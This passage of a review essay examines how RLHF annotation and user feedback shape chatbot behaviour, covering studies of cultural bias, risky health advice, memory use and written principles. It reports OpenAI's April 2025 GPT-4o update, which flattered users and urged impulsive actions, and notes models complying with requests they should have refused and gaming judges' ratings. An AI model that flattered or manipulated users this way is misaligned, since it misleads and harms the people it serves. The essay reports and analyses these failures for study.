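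A decisive experiment would give the same prompts and candidate answers to two pools of annotators from different populations. Half of each pool would follow one set of guidelines and half another, and each half would label every comparison, producing four sets of labels. The researchers would train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on each set and measure how often the eight models disagreed on new pairs of answers.

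They would also need a fifth set of labels, from new members of one pool working under the same guidelines, to show how much disagreement is due to chance. For example, if reward models from different pools disagreed on 14% of new pairs, and reward models from the same pool disagreed on 11%, the choice of pool would account for only about three percentage points. If changing the guidelines made a bigger difference than changing the pool, the designers' values would matter more than the annotators'. To test the influence of the prompts and candidate answers, they would need to collect labels again with different ones.

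At $0.50 a label, five sets of 100,000 comparisons each would cost $250,000. Each set would be large enough for the two small models to lose most of their inherited difference.

A first test could use existing labels. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts judged the same 10,461 comparisons, so researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's choices and compare the two. With so little data, though, pretraining would probably still strongly influence both models, so the test could understate how much the annotators matter.

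## How one set of learned preferences serves different situations

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. One is a nurse checking a figure before she talks to a patient, one is a healthy adult with a headache, and one has liver disease. The chatbot replies with the usual limit for adults. That suits the healthy adult, and the nurse can follow up if she needs more detail. But the person with liver disease could be harmed, because some painkillers are dangerous for them at the usual dose.

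A reply that added "ask a doctor first if you have liver disease" would serve all three, though two of them don't need that sentence. Whether RLHF favours this reply depends partly on the annotators. If they picture the healthy adult, they may see the extra sentence as padding, and the reward model will learn to penalise it.

An experiment would have to change only the preference data to show that annotation causes such failures. Most existing studies instead show that chatbots fail some users in a way that could result from labeling without context.

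### Before and after training, across cultures

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared the same models at up to three stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (where a model learns to imitate sample answers), and after preference training. The models, built on Llama 2 and Mistral, are now old, but comparing stages is still a good way to find where a problem begins.

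In one test, models read the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word, and then had to name the word. Before fine-tuning, they were right about 5% to 8% of the time, whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. One fine-tuned version of Mistral improved by 36.3 percentage points on American English, 27.9 on Nigerian and 20.3 on Indian. Accuracy rose for every dialect, but across the models the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training changed much less.

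The opinions in the models' answers also moved towards American ones. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' by 2.5 points, while Llama 2 Chat's were closer to Americans' by 3.5 points.

Human annotators could have caused this shift, but the study can't show that they did. Of the four main chat models in the study, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for the others. Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 Chat without preference training, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of human preferences from the effect of the sample answers.

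Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model whose bias didn't carry over to the chatbot trained with it. The reward model for a chatbot called Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 poll. But Starling itself ranked them much as other Mistral-based models did. They suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model had little chance to influence those answers.

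*Value Drifts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about values. Supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's stances, and training on widely used preference datasets then barely changed them, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed much the same values. Training on synthetic pairs whose answers differed more in values did change the model's stances.

In *CARE* (2025), training on people's judgments of culturally relevant answers raised models' average scores by up to 29% across three cultures. This is evidence that preference data affects how well a model serves different groups, though the effect was an improvement rather than a harm. The training did little for weaker models that lacked basic knowledge of a culture, which suggests that pretraining limits what annotators can fix.

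*Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models give priority to a culture's norms or an individual's preferences, before and after post-training. Llama moved furthest towards individual preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards cultural norms. Post-training includes several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show what preference data contributed to these changes.

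### Health advice, with and without the user's circumstances

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for one of these clients.

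The judge typically scored an answer 5 ("safe") for a generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable one. Health advice for users of medium vulnerability scored about 4. Financial advice scored slightly higher for the least vulnerable clients than for a generic user, so a profile didn't always lower the score.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The instructions for the high-vulnerability profiles called for several compounding risks, so lower scores were likely. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers.

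Users might avoid the problem by saying more about themselves. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each prompt. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave when it didn't see the profile. The models may have used the facts poorly, but part of the remaining gap could also come from facts they never received, since the judge saw 14 and the models saw at most five.

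Users and professionals largely agreed on which facts to include, so choosing different facts made little difference. For health questions, their top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the same rating method on real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored those conversations with and without that history. The table shows how many it rated high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or less.

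| Country | Conversations | High-risk, without history | High-risk, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge knew the user's history. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or lifting weights is safe for most people but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

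Some of the risks were like the one in the painkiller example. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without the history. A quarter contained recommendations for harmful treatments or remedies, a category that includes doses of prescription-strength drugs without safeguards.

Random error by the judge would raise scores as often as it lowered them, but about three times as many fell as rose, so it can't explain the overall change. But reading a list of someone's illnesses might make the judge more cautious about everything. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could test this by giving the judge a different user's history. The scores are also an AI judge's ratings of risk, and the researchers don't know whether anyone came to harm.

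They say that in the high-risk cases they examined, the facts needed to avoid harm were usually already in the user's history. But the histories go back to December 2022, before ChatGPT could remember anything between conversations, so in some cases the model had no access to what the user had said in earlier conversations.

The study also found that the high-risk share, measured without the history, rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although the newer GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that OpenAI may have tuned its models for a kind of helpfulness that makes them less likely to stop and refer people to a doctor. Annotators who reward direct answers could contribute to this tendency.

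Longer conversations could produce the same trend, however, because each conversation received the score of its riskiest reply. If every reply has a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with three replies has a 14% chance of counting as high-risk, and one with ten has a 40% chance.

Both health studies found answers that suit an ordinary user but put others at risk. Labels made without context could help to explain this pattern, but neither study traces its results to preference data, since neither compared models that differed only in their labels. The pattern also fits Malaviya and colleagues' finding that default answers seem to suit some groups better than others.

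### Assistants that know the user

An assistant with memory could learn that someone has liver disease and take it into account. It would also have to recognise when a remembered fact doesn't matter, such as when that person asks about a dose for a friend.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out which of a user's preferences applies. For example, one simulated researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. The model read eight earlier conversations, in which the user had revealed such preferences through feedback, then had to infer what the user would want in a new one.

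Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten models, found about 65% of the user's preferences, and only 49% of the preferences it inferred were right. When it received only the relevant conversations, those figures rose to 85% and 70%. Its written answers scored 9.6 out of 10 when the researchers told it the preference, compared with 7.2 when it had to infer it.

These results suggest that the models' main problem was finding the relevant information, since they could usually follow a preference once they knew it. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences, 86% relied on preferences from the wrong context. The users were simulated and all the models are now old. The study didn't vary the models' training, so it doesn't show whether different preference data would have helped.

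In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested newer models on a simpler problem. They put the user's preference directly in the model's input, along with 15 other memories, and varied only the situation. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation she can afford anything on sale, and in the other she has only enough credit for the self-serve urn.

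Models did this task both by choosing from four prepared replies and by writing their own. The table shows results for four of the eight models. The last two columns leave out cases where a model hedged by offering one answer that followed the preference and one that didn't.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
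|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Across all eight models, both written answers used the preference in 71% to 92% of pairs. The rate was about as high when the model had chosen the right prepared replies. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose the reply recommending the cheaper coffee but wrote an answer telling the user to skip the urn and walk to another café.

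The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. An AI judge decided whether an answer used the preference, and even implicit use counted. Two people checked 200 of the 1,227 pairs and agreed with the intended labels for 90% of them. But the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of those pairs before the check and had tested the models on the original versions. Some apparent failures may therefore come from situations where following the preference was reasonable.

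The stored memories seem to cause much of the behaviour. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's reliance on the preference in situations where it didn't fit fell from 67 to 11 on a scale of 0 to 100. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a stored preference as a requirement, but didn't test this explanation or examine whether the behaviour came from preference training.

### Filling gaps in financial questions

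In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a question leaves out a fact that changes the answer. They chose Indian mutual funds because the right answer for each interpretation can be calculated. Over three years, for example, one fund returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to people who bought it through a distributor. Someone who asks about the fund's return without saying how they bought it could need either figure.

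When models saw both figures with clear labels, most gave both. In 130 of the 145 answers that gave both, they kept the order in which the figures appeared in the data. Swapping the columns changed which figure came first in 61 of 84 matched cases. Fixed preferences from training can't explain those changes, because the model was the same each time.

When other details were missing, some answers did assume a default user. Some people described themselves as "investing since 2021" without saying whether they had invested once or every month. All 81 answers that didn't mention this gap assumed a single investment.

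In another test, an assistant had to calculate how much an investor would receive from selling a fund. The answer depended on whether the investor lived in India, because the fund has to withhold tax from investors abroad. When the researchers removed this fact from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never pointed out that anything was missing. For an investor abroad, that figure was about 16,500 rupees too high.

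The researchers picked that model because it had failed in earlier trials, so its result does not show how common the problem is. When the fact was available, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs.

In a separate test with a small model, making the model check whether its data matched the question cut wrong answers from 38 to 9 out of 53. But the model also asked the user a question 33 times, up from once, and the number of plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Annotators who dislike unnecessary questions would have some reason to rate such a model lower. Yadav and colleagues didn't test whether past annotators taught models to guess instead.

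### Other explanations

A chatbot could give the person with liver disease the wrong dose even if annotators made no mistakes. It might have learned the usual limit during pretraining, from text that seldom mentions exceptions. In a clear case of this kind from the financial study, GPT-4.1 applied an Indian tax rule that the government had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. When the researchers supplied the current rule in the prompt, the model answered correctly in all five runs.

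The cause could also be the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. An instruction to keep answers short might remove the warning about liver disease. In PairPref, a prompt that distinguished between whether a preference was true and whether it was relevant reduced GPT-6 Astra's use of the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%, but slightly increased it in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

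Finally, a model may have the right information but fail to use it. In 14 of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from a lookup that an investor lived abroad, but then repeated a figure that a tool had calculated for a resident.

Preference training could contribute to some of these failures. If annotators see a user's profile and reward answers that refer to it, a model might learn to mention stored preferences even where they don't fit. Feedback can change how a chatbot treats all its users, and OpenAI partly blamed user feedback when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But none of the studies of health advice, memory or finance compared a model before and after preference training.

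### Isolating the effect of annotation

Two recent studies include parts of the necessary design. *PLURAL* (2026) trained an existing Llama model on synthetic preferences and checked whether its answers moved closer to a particular country's values. The test used a different cultural framework from the one behind the training data, so a model couldn't do well just by learning the test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on 19,748 examples, after removing any that touched on the values under study. It then trained separate copies on 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. Because the copies shared a starting point, differences between them should come mostly from the preference data.

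The same approach would work for missing context. Researchers would collect real users' questions and the relevant facts about each user, such as liver disease. They would write pairs of answers that differ in how they handle those facts, because annotators can't reward a warning that neither answer contains. One group of annotators would see only the question, and another would also see the facts. The researchers would then give preference training to four copies of the same fine-tuned model and leave a fifth without it.

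| Annotators saw | Facts included in the training records |
|---|---|
| Question only | No |
| Question and facts | No |
| Question only | Yes |
| Question and facts | Yes |
| No preference training | – |

The most informative comparison is between the two models whose records include the facts. Their training data would differ only in the labels. Labels from annotators who never knew about the liver disease might teach the model to ignore it. Comparing the two models without facts in their records would show whether better-informed annotators produce a safer default, such as one that includes the warning, for users who say nothing about themselves.

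Doctors would judge the answers, knowing each user's situation but not which model wrote each answer. All five models would use the same system prompt, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with a second pretrained model. They would also need another set of question-only labels from new annotators to measure how much models differ by chance.

Three sets of 4,000 labels would cost $6,000 at $0.50 per label, though annotators who understand liver disease would charge more. Detecting a fall in unsafe answers from 20% to 15% would take about 900 test questions per model.

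Suppose both models with the facts in their records are told about the liver disease. If only the model trained on informed labels gives a safe dose, the other failed because its annotators lacked context. If both give an unsafe dose, the cause is more likely to be pretraining or poor use of the information. If the model without preference training already gives an unsafe dose, and training on question-only labels makes it no worse, the annotators failed to correct the problem but didn't create it.

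## Should the remedy be feedback from real users or written rules?

A developer might discover that many of its annotators see loyalty to an employer as a virtue and rated career advice higher when it reflected that view. The developer could discard their labels, study them or follow them. The right choice depends on why it collected the labels.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can hold authority of their own, so that their decisions bind the developer. An annotator's belief in loyalty has a different status in each role.

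| Annotators' role | Status of the belief in loyalty | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | An error, unless the designers share it | Overrule the label |
| Give evidence about a fact | A clue, worth as much as her knowledge of careers | Hire people with relevant expertise |
| Give evidence about a community's views | One sign of how common the belief is | Sample the community and keep the percentages |
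| Hold authority | A legitimate vote | Count it, even if the designers disagree |

Being hired by a developer doesn't give an annotator authority. Coyne thinks she could have it only as part of a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer agrees to accept the group's decisions. Neither InstructGPT's nor Anthropic's 2022 annotator pool was representative. He reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, since its researchers chose annotators partly for agreeing with them and wrote that they were aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which he reads as a request for evidence.

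Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say whose idea of helpfulness to use. Some annotators may have applied the company's, some their own, and some what they took to be most people's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little, though he doesn't test this. He also warns that a developer could present its annotators as independent while keeping control of the results, and so seem less responsible for harm than it is.

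He mainly recommends using separate annotation processes for separate qualities. Annotators would give evidence on whether a dose is correct, follow the designers on tone, and have the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The career prompt combines several such judgments. Whether resigning would end the engineer's visa is a factual question, but reasonable people disagree about whether loyalty matters more than fulfilment. Feedback from users could supply the missing fact, and written rules could make the disagreement about loyalty explicit.

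### Learning from the people who asked

The engineer doesn't have to guess who wrote her prompt. When she rates an answer, she knows about her visa, her savings and how much she dislikes her job. She also has a standing to judge the answer that no annotator has, because the advice affects her life.

People who use chatbots often already judge them by their own needs. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had informally tested models on their own prompts or tasks. The researchers then rewrote coding problems for four invented users and had AI judges apply each user's criteria. For a beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against a smaller OpenAI model rose from 3% to 77%, while with an impersonal rewording it was 6%. The models were answering different prompts, though, and no real beginner checked the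 AI judges' verdicts.

The simplest feedback a developer can collect from users is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which software can turn into a score for training. An edit contains more information, because the corrected text and the original already form a pair of better and worse answers. Follow-up messages need more interpretation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% tried again with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

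Jin and colleagues turned the corrections into training pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, and the rewrite became the preferred answer. The researchers also summarised each user's past conversations in a short profile and included it in training. OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out conversations.

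| Llama model | Comparisons won against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

About 14 of the roughly 20 points therefore didn't depend on what users said in their feedback. The gain also relied heavily on filtering. Training on users' corrections added 23.4 points on this kind of test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The filter used an existing reward model to remove low-quality examples, so the assumptions about good answers built into that model helped determine which users' feedback was used.

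Ten people also compared answers, and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They were judging other people's conversations, so even this test of learning from users relied on outside judges. The WildChat users had been replying to ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers replaced with Llama's before training, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers.

### Training without a reward model

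*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the rewrites nor the reward model. A language model can usually interpret a complaint once it appears in the input, and the method relies on this. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for one word.

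The software shows the model the objection and recalculates how likely each piece of its original answer would have been. The training signal for the piece y_i is

A_i = log [ P(y_i, given the conversation and the user's reply) / P(y_i, given the conversation) ]

Suppose the objection lowers the probability that the model continues after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, so training discourages the extra words. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its signal is +0.17, so training slightly encourages "YES". A single thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer, including the "YES".

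The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and by 0.8 to 2.5 points on four other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult technical prompts. These gains are encouraging for such messy data, but the benchmarks don't measure whether the people who wrote the messages would have preferred the new answers.

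The method can't use facts that the user never mentions. If the engineer replies "I can't just quit", the model may learn to suggest resigning less often, but the visa remains hidden context.

### Gaps in users' feedback

Software often fails to recognise feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled by hand which user messages in 109 conversations contained feedback, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Training on answers rewritten in response to complaints helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

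One of their comparisons illustrates why context matters to the judge as well as to the model. A strong model wrote two new answers to a question, one after reading the user's complaint and one from the question alone. A reward model given only the question preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. A judge without the complaint would therefore have marked down many answers that addressed it, and ordinary annotators are in much the same position. But even with the complaint, the reward model rated those answers no better than the ones written from the question alone.

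Praise can also be a poor training signal. Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would teach the model to comply with such requests.

Users also see only one version of most answers. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a 2026 paper about training assistants to predict users' replies, works around this by using the user's real reply to the draft she saw and a simulated user's reply to each discarded draft. The simulation brings back the guesswork about users that real feedback was supposed to replace.

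Other users give no feedback. Someone who follows bad advice may never return to the conversation, so the worst failures could be missing from the data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

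OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It lists several changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the problem.

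OpenAI did not say that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders can't separate the causes because OpenAI published no comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

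A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do harm when it gets too much weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal, but 2 points higher on users' approval. If w is the weight on approval, the flattering answer's advantage is

−1 + 2w

The honest answer scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one at w = 0.3, but 0.2 lower at w = 0.6. Weakening the main signal has the same effect as raising w, and a developer could weaken it by accident while adding several other signals.

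Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Flattery and hindsight

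The trial is some evidence that people like a flattering model, at least at first. But they were reacting to a whole update and may have liked other things about it, so the trial doesn't show that they liked the flattery itself.

Votes on public forums provide weaker evidence that approval does not always track sound reasoning. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, analysed 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, comparing each answer only with others to the same question. Popular answers tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, while explicit reasoning was slightly less common in them. The researchers treat votes as a measure of engagement, not preference. Most voters had not asked the question themselves, and emotional appeal does not necessarily involve flattery.

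Asking people later might correct for flattery. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this. The "hindsight" in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method comes only from the user's next message. If the engineer replies "Thanks, I'll hand in my notice tomorrow", the method would probably reinforce the advice that makes her lose the right to stay.

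A rating six months later would reflect what happened to her, but it would also reflect luck. Suppose asking for a transfer works out for 70% of people in her position and resigning works out for 60%. A developer would need to hear from about 350 people who followed each piece of advice to detect this difference reliably. Someone whose reckless resignation succeeded by luck might also praise the chatbot for it. People can misjudge an answer's value even after using it, as the crossword players did when they favoured a model that helped them little. Delayed ratings would therefore work best alongside a record of what happened, such as whether the user still had a job and a visa.

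### Principles that people can dispute

Written principles are easier to dispute than rankings. A critic who thinks that InstructGPT's annotators valued loyalty too highly would have to infer this from 33,000 sets of rankings, and could easily get it wrong. If a principle such as "before recommending a step that is hard to reverse, ask what the user could lose" were written down, an immigration lawyer could suggest an exception before training starts, and a user could point to the principle when a chatbot tells her to resign.

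Anthropic popularised training on written principles in 2022 with Constitutional AI. The model first used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and learned from the rewrites. An AI judge then used a principle to choose the better answer from each new pair, and its choices trained a reward model. The principles mainly concerned harm, and human annotators still judged helpfulness.

Coyne points out that this method combines two of his roles. Designers extend their judgment when they choose the principles, and the AI judge draws on its pretraining to decide what the words mean. In a later variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a more representative outside group chooses the principles. In another, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from annotators' existing choices, which could reveal a shared belief in loyalty that no annotator had mentioned.

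Rubrics are more specific. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt or type of task, usually with points for each. For the career prompt, it might give one point for five distinct ideas and two for checking whether the user can afford to resign. Anyone who reads it can see how much each consideration counts. But whoever writes it has to foresee what matters, and if it leaves out visas, a response gets no credit for raising them. A rubric can also make judges agree because they are counting the same things, as Malaviya and colleagues' checklist may have done.

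Developers now publish general principles for their chatbots, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2025, OpenAI described how it combined rules with feedback. It started from the Model Spec's principles and used signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users. Publishing the principle gave critics a standard to hold the company to, but it didn't prevent the failure, because OpenAI hadn't tested whether the model followed it. The company has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

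### Why rules still need judges

Someone has to decide what a principle requires in a particular case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) breaks this into steps. A human or AI judge interprets the request and its context, identifies the relevant principles, decides which takes priority if they conflict, and picks an answer. For the career prompt, "respect people's choices" might favour the advice to resign, while "avoid harm" might favour caution. A judge who doesn't know about the visa can't tell how serious the harm would be, however carefully the developer worded the principles.

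In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude judges have in deciding which answer is better. They compare judges' choices with a list of principles. If all the relevant principles favour the same answer, a judge who picks the other one is departing from them arbitrarily. When the principles conflict, a judge's choices over many cases show which ones she puts first.

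The researchers applied these measures to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public set of safety comparisons, and concluded that annotators had too much discretion. Which principles took priority in practice also differed between datasets and annotators. So two developers could publish the same list of principles, hire different annotators and train models with different values. Using the measures still requires someone to decide which answer better fits each principle, so they can't remove interpretation entirely.

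Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges and warn that unexamined discretion could turn alignment into a "kangaroo court". Legal systems also suggest a remedy. Statutes don't decide every case, but courts publish their reasons, and later courts can follow or overturn them. A developer could likewise publish difficult cases alongside its principles, explaining which answer it chose and why. Annotators would then learn more from the engineer's case than from the words "avoid harm".

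### Recording how annotators decide

Publishing annotators' reasons requires collecting them, which takes time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons contain enough information to justify the effort. They had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 comparisons of answers from HH-RLHF, with "neutral" as an option. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their work and talked through their decisions. The software also recorded what each annotator looked at, in what order and for how long.

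When the researchers gave a language model between one and eight of an annotator's past decisions, it predicted her other decisions up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a model given no information about her. Her spoken reasons helped most, while records of what she had looked at often made predictions worse. The 9.9-point gain is the largest from many combinations of models and settings, so a developer should expect a smaller one.

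Because the target was each annotator's own verdict, the results don't show whether she was right about the user. But her reasons could show which user she had in mind. If she says "he can always find another office job", a developer knows that her label doesn't apply to the engineer. Her reasons would be useful for this even if, as Polanyi's examples suggest, she leaves some of the real ones out.

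In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked how people read by blurring the text and having them reveal it with the mouse. Their 300 participants judged 1,000 comparisons, with three annotators for each. People reread part of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. The researchers say that annotators rarely revisited the prompt, but returns to the prompt were about as common as returns to the rejected answer.

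Annotators also tended to skip the ends of answers, so a warning about liver disease in the last sentence might earn no credit. Annotators who reread answers agreed with one another more often, but those who took longer agreed less, perhaps because difficult comparisons take more time.

These findings don't contradict the poor results He and colleagues got from reading records. They gave the model records of an annotator's past decisions but not of the decision it had to predict, so the model had no information about which answer she kept returning to. Reading records are probably more useful for finding comparisons that need a second look than for explaining anyone's values, and they contain nothing about the user's circumstances.

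### Helping users work out what they want

Feedback from users and rules that tell a chatbot to ask questions both rely on people knowing what matters. The engineer may not realise that her visa depends on her job. If she doesn't, she won't mention it, and asking about her preferences won't bring it up.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that an assistant should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. They divide the features of a choice into three types, using an idea from economics. When asked, people can state some preferences, such as a price limit. Others become clear only when people see examples, and some require an explanation first.

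In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone needed help with at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had requested, and in 75% after explanations. The study didn't check whether they held the same preferences a week later, so some answers may have been formed on the spot or given just to finish the task.

Current models are poor at helping simulated shoppers develop preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences. When it had to help the shopper develop them over five turns, the two together picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. The simulated shoppers were easier to help than real people, since one suitable example or explanation always gave them a lasting preference.

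For the career prompt, this approach could recover more context than any of the others. The chatbot could explain that some work visas end with the job, then ask whether the user has one. But whoever chooses the explanations can steer the user's preference. A chatbot that described only the risks of resigning would lead users to prefer staying, and their sincere ratings would then make its advice look good.

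### Weighing the remedies

None of these studies compared the remedies, so the table's entries are judgments based on the evidence for each. Exposure to manipulation covers both people who try to influence training and models that learn to get higher ratings from a judge without doing the task better.

| Remedy | User's context recovered | Values exposed | Privacy risk | Cost | Exposure to manipulation |
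|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Affects the rating, but stays hidden | Little | Low | Very low | High |
| Follow-up messages and edits | Whatever the user mentions | Some | High | Low, plus filtering | High |
| Principles and rubrics | None, unless they tell the model to ask | Most, except how judges apply them | Very low | Low to write, higher to test | Moderate |
| Annotators' reasons | None, but shows whom they pictured | Much, though reasons can be wrong | Moderate | High | Moderate |
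| Reading records | None | Very little | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Helping users form preferences | Potentially the most | Some | High | Users' time | High |

Privacy is the strongest objection to learning from conversations. The messages that would help a model most are often those in which people explain an illness or a legal problem. Jin and colleagues, who leave privacy protection to future work, built profiles that could collect such facts in one place. Situated annotation and reward models that take a written context could use some of the same facts without a user's name, but someone still has to collect them.

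User feedback and written principles fix different faults, so a developer shouldn't have to choose just one. Only users can say what their situation is, while outsiders can most easily find and challenge a value when it is in a written principle. The April update suggests a sensible way to combine them. Users' feedback could decide matters such as length and tone, where a mistake does little harm and the user is usually the best judge. Principles could limit what that feedback rewards, for example by giving no credit for praise that follows dangerous advice. This would resemble Coyne's separate processes and share their main difficulty, because someone must still decide what happens when the two conflict.

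### A trial of both remedies

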